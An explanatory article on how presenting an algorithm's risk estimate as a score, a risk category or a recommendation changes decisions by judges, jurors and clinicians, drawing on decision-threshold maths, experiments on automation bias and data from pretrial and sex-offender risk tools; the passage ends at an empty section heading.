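# Scores, Risk Categories and Recommendations: How the Form of an Algorithm's Output Affects Human Decisions

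## What separates a score, a risk category and a recommendation?

Algorithms now advise many of the people who make serious decisions about others. Pretrial tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, clinical tools estimate how likely a patient is to fall ill, and credit models estimate how likely a borrower is to default. A person usually makes the final decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a survey that found such algorithms in some part of every US state's criminal justice system. Arguments about these tools tend to concern their accuracy and bias, but a designer can present the same estimate as a number, a coloured label or an instruction, and that choice may change what the judge, doctor or lender does.

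A hypothetical defendant has an 18 per cent chance of missing court or being arrested again before trial. The judge's screen could show a score ("18%"), a risk category (the word "moderate" in an amber box) or a recommendation ("release"). A doctor could see the same three kinds of display for a patient with an 18 per cent chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, though the recommendation would probably be "treat".

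A risk score is a number, either a probability or a points total from a checklist, which ranks people without giving a probability. A risk category is a named or coloured range of scores, such as amber. A recommendation names the action to take, such as "release" or "treat". A cutoff is the score at which a case passes from one category or recommendation to the next.

### Where each output sits

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a standard framework in engineering psychology, separates four functions that a machine can take over: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. In the bail case, acquisition means pulling the defendant's record, analysis means turning the record into an estimate, decision selection means choosing between release and detention, and implementation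 means issuing the order. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate the four to different degrees.

The figure of 18 per cent belongs to information analysis, while the recommendation "release" belongs to decision selection, though at a modest level of automation as long as the judge can refuse it. The amber label is harder to classify. Grouping scores is still analysis, since "moderate" names no action, but somebody had to decide where amber starts and stops, and a judge can hardly avoid taking the colour as a hint. In experiments, the harm from faulty automation also clusters at the boundary between analysis and decision selection. A vendor or public agency that calls a tool analysis-only is claiming that it stops short of that boundary and leaves the choice of action to a person.

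Albright describes a similar spectrum for courts, from no algorithm, to predictions alone, to predictions with recommendations, to rules that dictate the outcome. Researchers have often compared courts that have an algorithm with courts that don't, but haven't asked whether the judges who had one received only a prediction or a recommendation as well. The measured effect of the algorithm therefore combines the effect of learning the risk with the effect of being told how to respond to it.

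### The decision threshold

Getting from 18 per cent to "release" takes something that the estimate does not contain: a view of how bad each kind of mistake is. Let "acting" mean detaining the defendant or treating the patient. Acting on someone who would have been fine is a false alarm, with cost *F*. Failing to act on someone who then absconds or has a heart attack is a miss, with cost *M*. Write *p* for the probability of the bad event, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Holding back goes wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the cheaper course when

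*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to ***p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)**.

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) starts from the same two expected costs. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the idea to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Their version is 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick person and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Only the ratio of *B* to *H* matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either error.

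Two judges can agree that the defendant has an 18 per cent risk of absconding and still make different decisions. One thinks that releasing a person who absconds is four times as bad as detaining a person who would have come back. That judge's threshold for detention is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, so this judge releases the defendant. The other thinks it is nine times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 10 per cent, and detains the defendant. A tool built on the first judge's values would display "release" and one built on the second's would display "detain", and better data would not settle which is right.

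Something similar happened in England in 2014, when NICE, which writes guidance for the health service there, announced in *Taking further steps to tackle the risk from heart attacks and strokes* that it was halving the ten-year risk at which doctors should start preventive treatment, from 20 per cent to 10. A patient at 18 per cent went from below the threshold to above it without any change in health. NICE based its case on evidence that statins, which lower cholesterol, are safe and effective even at low risk, and on their falling price. It did not state a ratio of errors, but the formula implies four to one for the old threshold and nine to one for the new one. NICE's *Quality statement 3* still uses the 10 per cent threshold. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* does the same calculation for a proposed statin threshold of 7.5 per cent and gets about twelve to one.

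Thresholds can also be high. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donor kidneys, uses the formula to decide when an organ should stay in the normal waiting-list sequence. Its main results assume that wrongly taking a kidney out of sequence is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so a kidney stays only if the model gives at least a two-thirds probability that keeping it in sequence is right. Across all the ratios of harm between the two errors in the paper, the threshold runs from 10 per cent to about 91 per cent.

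The simple formula leaves out the harm that can follow a correct decision. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) includes this harm in an example using a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper sets the harm of a missed cancer at 95, of a cancer caught and treated at 15 (some of those patients still die or suffer badly) and of needless surgery at 5. Catching a cancer therefore prevents 80 units of harm, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), about 6 per cent. The cutoff that produced the fewest wrong classifications in the data was 31 per cent. A woman with an 18 per cent risk would qualify for intervention under the first threshold but not the second. The second implicitly assumes that missing a cancer is no worse than operating on a benign tumour.

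Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that the classic formula suits the question "does this patient have cancer?" better than "will this patient have another blood clot?" In the second question, the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, so the formula counts it twice. They instead divide the harm of treatment by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a drug prevents a quarter of events and causes harm as serious as the event in 3 per cent of the people who take it, the threshold is 12 per cent. If it harms 5 per cent, the threshold is 20 per cent. The ratios of four to one and nine to one are therefore only a rough translation of what NICE decided, though a patient with an 18 per cent risk can still fall above or below the threshold. All these calculations assume that the estimates are calibrated, meaning that of 100 people with an estimate of 18 per cent, about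 18 go on to have the event.

### What a category drops and a recommendation adds

If amber covers everything from 10 to 30 per cent, a judge who sees amber cannot tell 18 from 29, so the judge with a 20 per cent threshold doesn't know whether the risk is above or below it. Wynants and colleagues object to risk groups for this reason, and because two people with nearly equal risks can get different labels. They make an exception for emergency medicine and other settings that leave little room for deliberation, where groups each tied to a set response helped people to act.

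Dividing risk into categories also suggests that something changes at the cutoffs, and sometimes the best action does. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for a doctor who can order a further test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat at once above the upper one, and test in between. An amber band that matched the middle zone would mean "find out more". But designers often set cutoffs ad hoc, according to Wynants and colleagues, or by a purely statistical criterion, and a user can't tell from the colour how a cutoff was chosen.

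A recommendation sets the threshold for action. Albright calls it a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and Kentucky's pretrial system shows how widely that mapping can vary. A checklist gave each defendant up to 24 points. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high, and court officers told judges the level, but not the points, over the phone. In June 2011 a new state law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation contained less information than the level, since it grouped low and moderate together, but it set a threshold for release at 14 points. About 90 per cent of cases fell below that threshold, whereas judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 per cent. A threshold of about 4 points would have matched existing practice. Judges could still override the recommendation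 by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

### Deference and agreement

Deference is the change in a person's decision that the output causes. It is easy to confuse with agreement, which is the share of decisions that match the tool and is much simpler to count. Here are three invented judges with 100 cases each.

| Judge | Decisions that would match the tool without seeing it | Decisions that match after seeing it | Agreement rate | Net movement toward the tool |
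|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90% | 0 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 90% | 30 |
| C | 96 | 90 | 90% | −6 |

Judge A already thought much as the tool's designers did. Judge B changed course in 30 cases, and Judge C moved away from the tool, perhaps out of dislike for it. An agreement rate of 90 per cent, or equivalently an override rate of 10 per cent, is consistent with all three. A low override rate therefore doesn't prove that a tool determines judges' decisions, nor does a high one prove that judges ignore it.

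Experimenters usually ask for a decision, show the advice and then ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found some version of this sequence in 20. Without it, researchers cannot separate reliance on the tool from what would have happened anyway (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*). Even with it, some cases are uninformative, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) does not infer reliance when the first decision already matches the advice. The sequence is also a little artificial, because courts do not normally ask judges to decide twice, and a person who has just committed to an answer may cling to it. The participants were not much like judges either, since 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

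Deference can be good or bad. Suppose someone could establish afterwards that, of the 40 cases where Judge B first disagreed with the tool, the judge was right in 20 and the tool in 20. Judge B gave way in 18 of the cases where the tool was right and in 12 where it was wrong. Casolin and colleagues describe two measures for this. Relative AI reliance is the share of the judge's initial errors that were corrected after good advice, here 18 out of 20. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first decisions that the judge kept despite bad advice, here 8 out of 20. The tool therefore led Judge B to correct 18 mistakes and make 12 new ones, a net improvement of six cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) would set a higher standard than improvement, comparing Judge B's performance with the best possible from combining the judge's own predictions and the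 tool's.

The twelve new mistakes are what one would expect from automation bias, which means following an automated output without giving enough weight to contrary evidence. One measure from Casolin and colleagues divides the odds of abandoning a correct decision for wrong advice by the odds of keeping it. A result above 1 counts as automation bias, and Judge B's is about 1.6. But the number of times a judge abandons a correct decision doesn't show how the judge reasoned, because someone who weighs all the evidence will also sometimes follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

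### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

In a real court, the first column of the table is usually blank because nobody records what the judge would have done without the tool. Regression discontinuity offers one way to estimate the tool's effect without that record. According to *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023), it requires a score, a cutoff and a "treatment" that starts at the cutoff, which here may be only a colour on a screen. Suppose amber begins at 15 per cent. Defendants at 14.8 and 15.2 per cent are practically alike, yet the judge sees green for one and amber for the other. If judges detain 20 per cent of defendants just below the cutoff and 29 per cent of those just above, the jump of nine percentage points estimates the effect of crossing it. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) explains that the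 comparison depends on nobody being able to control precisely which side of the cutoff a score falls on, as an officer might by leaving a point off the checklist. The estimate applies only near the cutoff, not to a defendant at 40 per cent. It also includes the effects of everything that changes at the cutoff. In Kentucky after June 2011, crossing from 13 points to 14 changed both the risk level and the recommendation, while crossing from 5 to 6 changed only the level.

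## Do people judge the same risk differently when it is shown as a number or as a category?

In most experiments that compare the two formats, people judge the same risk differently when it is shown as a number than when it is shown as a category. However, researchers have usually measured how risky a case seemed to people, not what they decided. Experimenters randomly assign people to groups and show every group the same case with the same score, changing only the wording. Any systematic difference between the groups therefore comes from the wording.

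### Jurors

Varela and colleagues (2014) tested this with the Static-99R, a tool that forensic evaluators use to assess the risk posed by sexual offenders. According to Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*, they gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a tutorial on the tool and a description of an offender and his crimes. His score was 1 in some versions and 6 in others. The report expressed the score as a category such as "high", as a comparison with other sexual offenders, or as the percentage of a reference group that reoffended within five years. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how likely the man was to offend again, how dangerous he was, and how strongly they supported the strictest and most expensive supervision. The researchers combined the three ratings into one measure of perceived risk.

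People who read a category rated the man with a score of 6 as riskier than the man with a score of 1. People who read a percentage rated the two men almost identically, and those who read the comparison rated them only slightly differently. The high scorer also seemed notably riskier when the report used a category than when it used either other format. Yet nearly everyone in every group expected the man to reoffend within five years, so even the label "low" did not reassure people much. Those who read about a low score tended to call the results unimportant and hard to understand.

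Part of the reason may be that jurors find even a small risk of reoffending alarming, so a low percentage does not reassure them. In *How Likely Is "Likely To Reoffend" in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, Knighton, Murrie and colleagues questioned 153 real jurors from 14 hearings after they had deliberated. Of these, 81.7 per cent thought that a 15 per cent chance of reoffending made a person "likely to reoffend".

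In a simulated civil commitment hearing, mock jurors decided whether to confine someone because of the risk of further sexual violence. An expert presented a Static-99R result at one of four risk levels, either in words or in numbers. Jurors voted for commitment more often as the risk rose, but only when the expert used words. They also overestimated how often offenders reoffend, especially when the expert described a higher risk in words. Using categories therefore made jurors' verdicts follow the assessment more closely, but it also made their beliefs about the actual risk less accurate.

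These results may not hold for every audience. *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, a later adaptation of the experiment by Varela and colleagues, links perceptions of risk to both the offender's score and the personality of the person reading the report.

### Numeracy, and labels added to numbers

Jurors may disregard a percentage because they can't tell whether it is large. Numeracy is the ability to understand numbers and use them in a judgement, which takes more than arithmetic. A patient can know that 20 per cent means one in five and still not know whether that is a high risk for a broken bone. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that patients who see results from FRAX, a fracture-risk calculator, often think a high score, such as 20 per cent or more, is low or intermediate. Another common error is denominator neglect, in which people notice the 10 in "10 out of 100"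 and overlook the 100.

A label can help people interpret an unfamiliar number. According to evaluability theory, which *“R” you getting this?* applies to infection statistics, people make more use of such a number when something next to it helps them judge whether it is good or bad. Experts can also find scores hard to interpret. *Is a score enough?* argues that radiologists may disagree about whether an AI score of 2 or 3 warrants a biopsy, because scores between the lowest and the highest have no inherent interpretation.

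Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2009), in *Bringing meaning to numbers*, tested labels in four experiments on health judgements and choices. They added boundary lines and labels to graphs of quality-of-care figures, sorting the figures into better and worse. People then used the figures more, and less numerate participants relied less on an irrelevant emotional state, such as a passing mood. The choices were about quality of care, and the figures stayed on the page throughout, so the experiments did not test the effect of replacing a number with a category.

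Sinayev, Peters and colleagues (2015) asked a similar question about side effects in *Presenting Numeric Information with Percentages and Descriptive Risk Labels*. They told 368 members of an American internet panel about a hypothetical cholesterol drug and gave the chance of each side effect as a percentage or a frequency, with or without a risk label. In the comprehension test, people who saw a percentage with a label identified the right likelihood from a table 95 per cent of the time, against an average of 81 per cent in the other three groups. Their willingness to take the drug, on a scale from 0 to 6, averaged 3.3, against 2.95 in the other groups.

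Comprehension improved substantially, but willingness to take the drug rose by only about a third of a point. Neither gain is purely the effect of a label, since one of the three comparison groups also saw a label, alongside a frequency. Willingness depended less on age and numeracy when labels were present. But people who say they would take an imaginary drug may not take a real one, and the panel was older, richer and better educated than the country as a whole.

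### What professionals do with a probability

Doctors see more probabilities than jurors do, but they too can make mistakes when combining them. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and that a test flags 90 per cent of those who have it and 9 per cent of those who don't. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease, and the test flags 9 of them along with about 89 of the 990 healthy patients. Only 9 of the 98 flagged patients, or about 9 per cent, are ill. Someone who neglects the base rate (how common the disease is) will guess a figure much closer to 90 per cent. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that physicians often made errors of this kind when they worked from conditional probabilities, and did far better when the same information was given as counts of people. So people can judge the same risk differently even when both versions are numbers.

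A well-built risk model has already done that calculation, so the doctor does not need to repeat it. The doctor still has to decide how much the model's answer should change an opinion formed from other evidence. Two large experiments show that people do this inconsistently.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 clinicians and other raters from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. The raters answered first without help and then with one of several aids. When the AI gave a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent. Accuracy did not improve when the AI gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or when it retrieved similar images with known diagnoses.

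The first two aids are both numbers, so comparing them doesn't test numbers against categories. The malignancy figure didn't help because raters had to choose a specific diagnosis, though Tschandl and colleagues suggest that it might still help with a yes-or-no choice such as whether to take a biopsy. Raters were also more likely to switch to the AI's preferred diagnosis when its probability was much higher than that of their own. That made them vulnerable when the researchers altered the output to give a random wrong diagnosis the highest probability. A median gain of 9.5 percentage points became a median loss of 6.3, and experts did worse too.

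In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The radiologists gave their own probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, judged against the pooled opinion of five specialists. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between its estimates and theirs by 18 per cent, but did not improve their performance on average. It improved performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened it when the AI's probability was in the middle range.

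Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people give to the AI's evidence (*b*) and to their own assessment (*d*). The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the person gives the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They found that *d* was close to 1 and *b* was lower.

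A hypothetical radiologist's own reading gives a 20 per cent chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's output is six times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, the odds should rise to 6 to 4, or 60 per cent. With *b* at 0.5, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 38 per cent. That is too low but still better than 20 per cent, and under-weighting alone could never make good information harmful.

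The harm comes from a second mistake, which is to treat the AI's output as independent of the radiologist's own evidence. Both are based on the same X-ray, and perhaps the same faint shadow influenced both the radiologist's judgement and the AI's output. Given what the radiologist has already taken into account, the output may multiply the odds of disease by only one and a half, in which case the correct probability is about 27 per cent. A radiologist who treats the output as independent and gives it half the weight it would then deserve still arrives at 38 per cent, which is now too high. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model with both mistakes best fitted the radiologists' judgements. They did not test a categorical display, but one seems unlikely to prevent the double counting, since a doctor would still need to know how much of the AI's output was new information.

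### Recent comparisons of numeric and categorical AI output

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, compared a category with a number among 51 American oncologists. Each oncologist read the cases of three patients with advanced lung cancer, estimated how long each patient would live, and said whether to refer them to palliative care and whether to discuss advance care planning. The oncologists then saw one sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The sentence gave a range of months, a ranking of the patient's prognosis as good, intermediate or poor relative to the oncologist's other patients, or both.

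| What the algorithm's sentence contained | Estimates within a third of the benchmark |
|---|---|
| No algorithm (first answer) | 54.9% |
| Category only | 56.8% |
| Range of months only | 82.3% |
| Range and category | 88.2% |

The comparison was a little unfair to the category. The question asked for months, and the range of months was centred on the benchmark, so an oncologist could score well by copying it. "Poor compared with your other patients" doesn't help a doctor estimate months unless the doctor knows how long those other patients live. Still, the result is the opposite of the jury results, where the category changed people's judgments and the percentage did not. Jurors were judging how dangerous somebody seemed, and a word like "high" is almost an answer to that question already.

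The oncologists rarely changed their recommendations. After reading the algorithm's prediction, they changed 1.3 per cent of their recommendations on care planning and 0.7 per cent of those on palliative care, with the same pattern in every format. This was partly because they had already recommended planning in 82 per cent of cases and palliative care in 70 per cent, which left less room for an increase. But for the patient with a good prognosis, they had recommended palliative care only 43 per cent of the time, so there was room to change. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have stuck to the answer they had just given, or that the new estimate did not cross the threshold at which they would act.

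*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) examined what people learn from categories and from probabilities. Three hundred novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with an AI that was right about 94 per cent of the time, and then judged more cells without it. During practice, a third saw only the AI's category for each cell. Another third saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, and the rest saw corrected probabilities, most close to 0 or 100 per cent.

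Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. All three groups began far too confident. On the fitted curve for the cautious group, when participants said 95 per cent, the true figure was a little over 70 per cent at first and about 83 per cent by the end. The corrected probabilities were nearly always 2 or 98 per cent, so they conveyed little more than the categories did and improved calibration no more. Accuracy in sorting the cells rose by about three percentage points in all three groups. Participants gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's, so the experiment did not test whether people defer to the AI when they make a decision.

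*Believing without Seeing* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its participants saw numerical scores for the quality of an AI's explanations, and they responded to the numbers themselves. Their accuracy and over-reliance were almost the same whether the screen called the score "visual fidelity" or just "AI confidence".

A category can also hide a number that ought to change the decision. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys, 2026) makes this argument about medical AI that reports only the most likely label. Suppose a model is 70 per cent sure that a scan belongs in a "probably benign" group, where 1 per cent of patients have cancer, and 30 per cent sure that it belongs in a "suspicious" group, where 30 per cent do. The patient's risk is 0.7 × 1 per cent plus 0.3 × 30 per cent, or 9.7 per cent. The model would report only "probably benign", and a doctor who took that to mean a 1 per cent risk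 would underestimate the patient's risk by a factor of nearly ten.

### Showing the number and the category together

Many tools compromise by showing both the number and the category. Including the number corrects some of the errors people make when they see only words. In an internet survey of 905 people, which used the same panel and hypothetical drug as Sinayev and colleagues, some participants read about side effects only in words, while others saw figures, sometimes with a label as well. Among less numerate participants, 69 per cent of those who saw only words overestimated the risk, compared with 18 per cent of those who saw figures. Among more numerate participants, the shares were 66 and 6 per cent.

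But patients who get a word and a number together still tend to expect more side effects than patients who get the number alone. Sinayev and colleagues found higher comprehension with labelled percentages, which also suggests that people keep using a label when the number is beside it. The size of the label's remaining effect is poorly measured. *Words or numbers?*, a review of randomised trials on side effects, found ten eligible trials, only one of which included a combined description. The experiment by Varela and colleagues had no group that saw both, so it can't show whether "high risk, 30 per cent" would have affected jurors like the word or like the percentage.

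Studies differ on which form users prefer. In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, a study of a suicide-risk tool, 11 clinicians (73 per cent) preferred percentages to categories, though they also wanted clearer guidance on interpreting them. In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026), Los Angeles County residents who looked at a proposed wildfire-risk app chose colour bands most often, and some asked what "72/100 High Risk" really meant. That display combined a number with a category but did not give the likelihood of a fire.

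## What probability does "high risk" stand for?

"High risk" does not stand for any particular probability. In some groups given that label, most people went on to be violent, and in others hardly anyone did. A judge who sees only the label can't tell which kind of group the defendant belongs to.

### How often "high risk" people offend

In *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* (2014), Singh, Fazel and colleagues gathered results on 13,045 people from 47 studies of eight widely used tools for predicting violence. On average, 54.8 per cent of the people rated high risk were violent during follow-ups that averaged about four and a half years, but the share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across samples. To allow for the different lengths of follow-up, they also calculated yearly rates, which had a median of 12.9 per cent. Half the samples fell between 6.5 and 19 per cent a year.

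The average yearly rate among high-risk people was 7.1 per cent for the Static-99, an earlier version of the tool used in the jury experiments, 22.4 per cent for the VRAG, which also adds up points, and 40.6 per cent for the HCR-20, a checklist that leaves the final rating to the clinician. The most extreme yearly figures are doubtful, because Singh and colleagues divided each rate by the length of follow-up and capped the result at 100 per cent. A ward where 10 per cent of high-risk patients were violent within a month would count as 100 per cent a year. But even within the middle half of the samples, the highest rate is nearly three times the lowest.

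Some of this variation arises because the base rate of violence differs between settings. Suppose a tool gives a high-risk rating to 60 per cent of the patients who will be violent and 20 per cent of those who won't. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients will be violent, the high-risk group contains 60 who will be violent and 180 who won't, so its rate of violence is 25 per cent. In a secure hospital where 400 of 1,000 will be violent, the group contains 240 who will be violent and 120 who won't, so the rate is 67 per cent. The tool separates the two kinds of patient equally well in both places, but "high risk" stands for a very different probability in each. In the real data, each extra percentage point of violence among people *not* rated high risk was associated with 7 per cent higher odds of violence among those who were. Singh and colleagues ask whether practitioners who can't estimate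 the local base rate should use high-risk categories at all.

Rates can be much lower before trial. US federal court officers use the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), which gives a defendant up to 15 points and one of five numbered categories. *Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)* (Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp, 2024) reports the outcomes for 114,827 defendants who were free before trial.

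| PTRA category | Missed court or absconded | Arrested for any offence | Arrested for a violent offence | Any adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35% | 2.95% | 0.49% | 5.01% |
| 2 | 1.08% | 6.24% | 1.09% | 12.44% |
| 3 | 2.23% | 10.24% | 1.99% | 21.55% |
| 4 | 3.31% | 14.90% | 2.91% | 30.86% |
| 5 | 4.16% | 17.44% | 3.61% | 36.55% |

Nearly two-thirds of the defendants in the top category had no adverse event, and more than 96 per cent had no arrest for violence. The 36.55 per cent in the last column includes people who lost their release for breaking its conditions, so it does not measure crime and flight alone. These figures probably understate the risk of the whole category, because judges had already detained many defendants, and those detained had higher scores on average.

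The categories keep roughly the same meaning over time. *Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks, 2018) examined an earlier group of 85,369 released defendants and found adverse events for 5, 11, 20, 29 and 36 per cent of defendants in the five categories respectively. A category can therefore stand for a fairly steady probability when officers apply one tool to one population. Readers can go wrong when they assume that a label means the same for another tool, place or outcome.

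### Relative and absolute categories

An absolute category covers a stated range of probabilities, such as 10 to 20 per cent. A relative category shows where a person ranks among other people. COMPAS, a commercial assessment used in American courts and prisons, uses relative categories. Its developer, Northpointe, ranks a person's score against those of a norm group and divides the ranking into ten equal parts, or deciles. For the scale that predicts missed court dates, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) defines deciles 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. About 30 per cent of the norm group is therefore high risk, whether 5 or 50 per cent of the group will miss court.

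The risk category also depends on the norm group. Northpointe (2012) offered agencies several, including people under community supervision, people in jail, prison inmates and a mixture. Prisoners tend to score higher than people on probation, so someone in the eighth decile of a probation group might be only in the sixth decile of a prison group. The same answers would then be rated "medium" instead of "high".

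Relative categories suit some purposes well. An agency with treatment places for a tenth of its caseload can use a ranking to find the riskiest tenth. A judge deciding whether to detain someone needs an estimate of the probability itself, because the decision threshold is a probability. The judge could know that a defendant is riskier than 80 per cent of other defendants without knowing whether the defendant's risk is above 20 per cent.

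### Four ways to set the cutoffs

A designer can divide scores into equal-sized groups, such as deciles, or at natural breaks, where the rate of the event jumps. The PTRA's designers did something like the latter, grouping its scores by what Cohen and colleagues call "visual inspection and confirmation of best fit". But the breaks are hard to see in the later data, because the rate of adverse events rises by a statistically significant amount with most one-point increases in score. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp suggest that reporting the score itself or adding more categories might be better.

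A third method uses multiples of a typical or base rate, so "high" might mean twice the average risk. The fourth starts from the actions available. The manual for the sexual-offending tool, *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a jurisdiction that wants to send its riskiest 10 per cent to intensive treatment. That jurisdiction can define a level as the top 10 per cent of scores.

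These methods can give the same person different labels. Suppose that 90 of 900 defendants, or 10 per cent, miss court. The first method divides the defendants into thirds. Under the second, a score is low if the rate of missed court among defendants with that score is less than half that base rate, high if it is at least twice the base rate, and medium otherwise.

| Score | Defendants | Miss court | Rate | Label from equal thirds | Label from multiples of the base rate |
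|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 3 | 2% | Low | Low |
| 2 | 150 | 6 | 4% | Low | Low |
| 3 | 150 | 9 | 6% | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | 150 | 15 | 10% | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | 150 | 21 | 14% | **High** | **Medium** |
| 6 | 150 | 36 | 24% | High | High |

A defendant with 5 points has a 14 per cent risk under both methods but is "high" under one and "medium" under the other. If the court set its top category by the number of supervision places it had, "high" would start at 4 points with 450 places and at 6 points with 150.

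Suppose the court begins sending text reminders and every rate in the table halves. The labels would stay the same under equal thirds, because nobody's rank has changed, and under multiples of the base rate, because the base rate has halved too. Defendants with 6 points would still be "high risk", at 12 per cent, although they would now be less likely to miss court than the "medium" defendants with 5 points used to be. Only an absolute cutoff, such as 20 per cent, would change their label to reflect the lower rate.

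Some agencies also set separate cutoffs for men and women. In US federal prisons, the high category for general reoffending starts at 44 points for men and 50 for women, according to the Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*. For violent reoffending, it starts at 31 for men and 26 for women. Men and women have separate scales, so equal scores don't necessarily mean equal risks, but a reader who knows only the points could easily pick the wrong label.

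### The five-level system

In *A Five-Level Risk and Needs System*, Hanson, Bourgon and colleagues (2017) tried to give American corrections a common language for risk, so that "Level III", for example, would in principle mean the same whichever tool produced it. Each of the five levels has a range of reoffending rates and a description of the people in it. People in Level I are generally law-abiding and no riskier than the general population. Those in Level III are typical offenders with several problems that contribute to their offending, such as drug use. Those in Level V have most of the major problems, which are severe and long-standing.

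The system was difficult to apply to sexual offending, which has much lower recorded rates of reoffending. The Static-99R's developers found no group that was virtually certain to commit another sexual offence, so they left out Level V and split Level IV in two. The table compares the original ranges, as described in *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021), with the Static-99R rates from Helmus and colleagues.

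| Level | Original system: any reoffending within two years | Static-99R: sexual reoffending within five years |
|---|---|---|
| I | Under 5% | 0.7–1.1% |
| II | 5–30% | 1.6–2.2% |
| III | 30–49% | 3.2–6.5% |
| IV | 50–84% | IVa: 9.2–12.8%; IVb: 17.6–48.7% |
| V | 85% or more | Not used |

The same level can thus stand for a 40 per cent risk on one tool and a 5 per cent risk on another. The tools predict different outcomes, and someone may reasonably worry more about a 5 per cent chance of a sexual offence than a 40 per cent chance of theft. But a reader who sees "Level III" has to know which outcome it refers to. The rate also depends on the population. A Static-99R score of 2 puts a man in Level III whichever figures the evaluator uses, but the five-year rate is 4.6 per cent in ordinary correctional samples and 11.3 per cent in groups already selected as high risk.

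Hogan and Olver tested whether two tools would put the same man in the same risk level. They compared the Static-99R, which relies on criminal history and other fixed facts, with the part of the VRS-SO that rates things treatment might change. Among 1,404 men, the levels matched in 35.2 per cent of cases. Random assignment in the same proportions would have matched in about 26 per cent. The tools placed 18.4 per cent of the men at least two levels apart, so not all the mismatches were cases near a cutoff.

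This is a hard test of agreement because the two tools cover different things. Their developers also set the levels differently. The Static-99R's top level has about four times the expected rate of Level III, while the VRS-SO's top level is the top 5 per cent of scores. Agreement was a little better, though still only fair, between the Static-99R and the part of the VRS-SO that also relies on fixed facts, so even there the shared level names did not mean the same thing.

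The invented defendant's problem also arises in practice, where new labels can affect decisions about treatment and supervision. Hogan and Olver describe a study of an outpatient programme for sexual violence, where probation officers often sent people to find out whether they needed compulsory treatment or closer supervision. Under the old categories, 45 per cent of the sample had been in the lowest of five groups. The five-level system put people with the same scores in Level III, the middle level.

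The system remains in use. The State of Minnesota's *Supervision Standards Table* (2026) describes people in the highest level as virtually certain to reoffend, with an average reoffending rate of 90 per cent. It pairs this level with long-term, intensive intervention and weekly monitoring, so the category is close to a recommendation for the supervising officer.

### Standard words for probabilities

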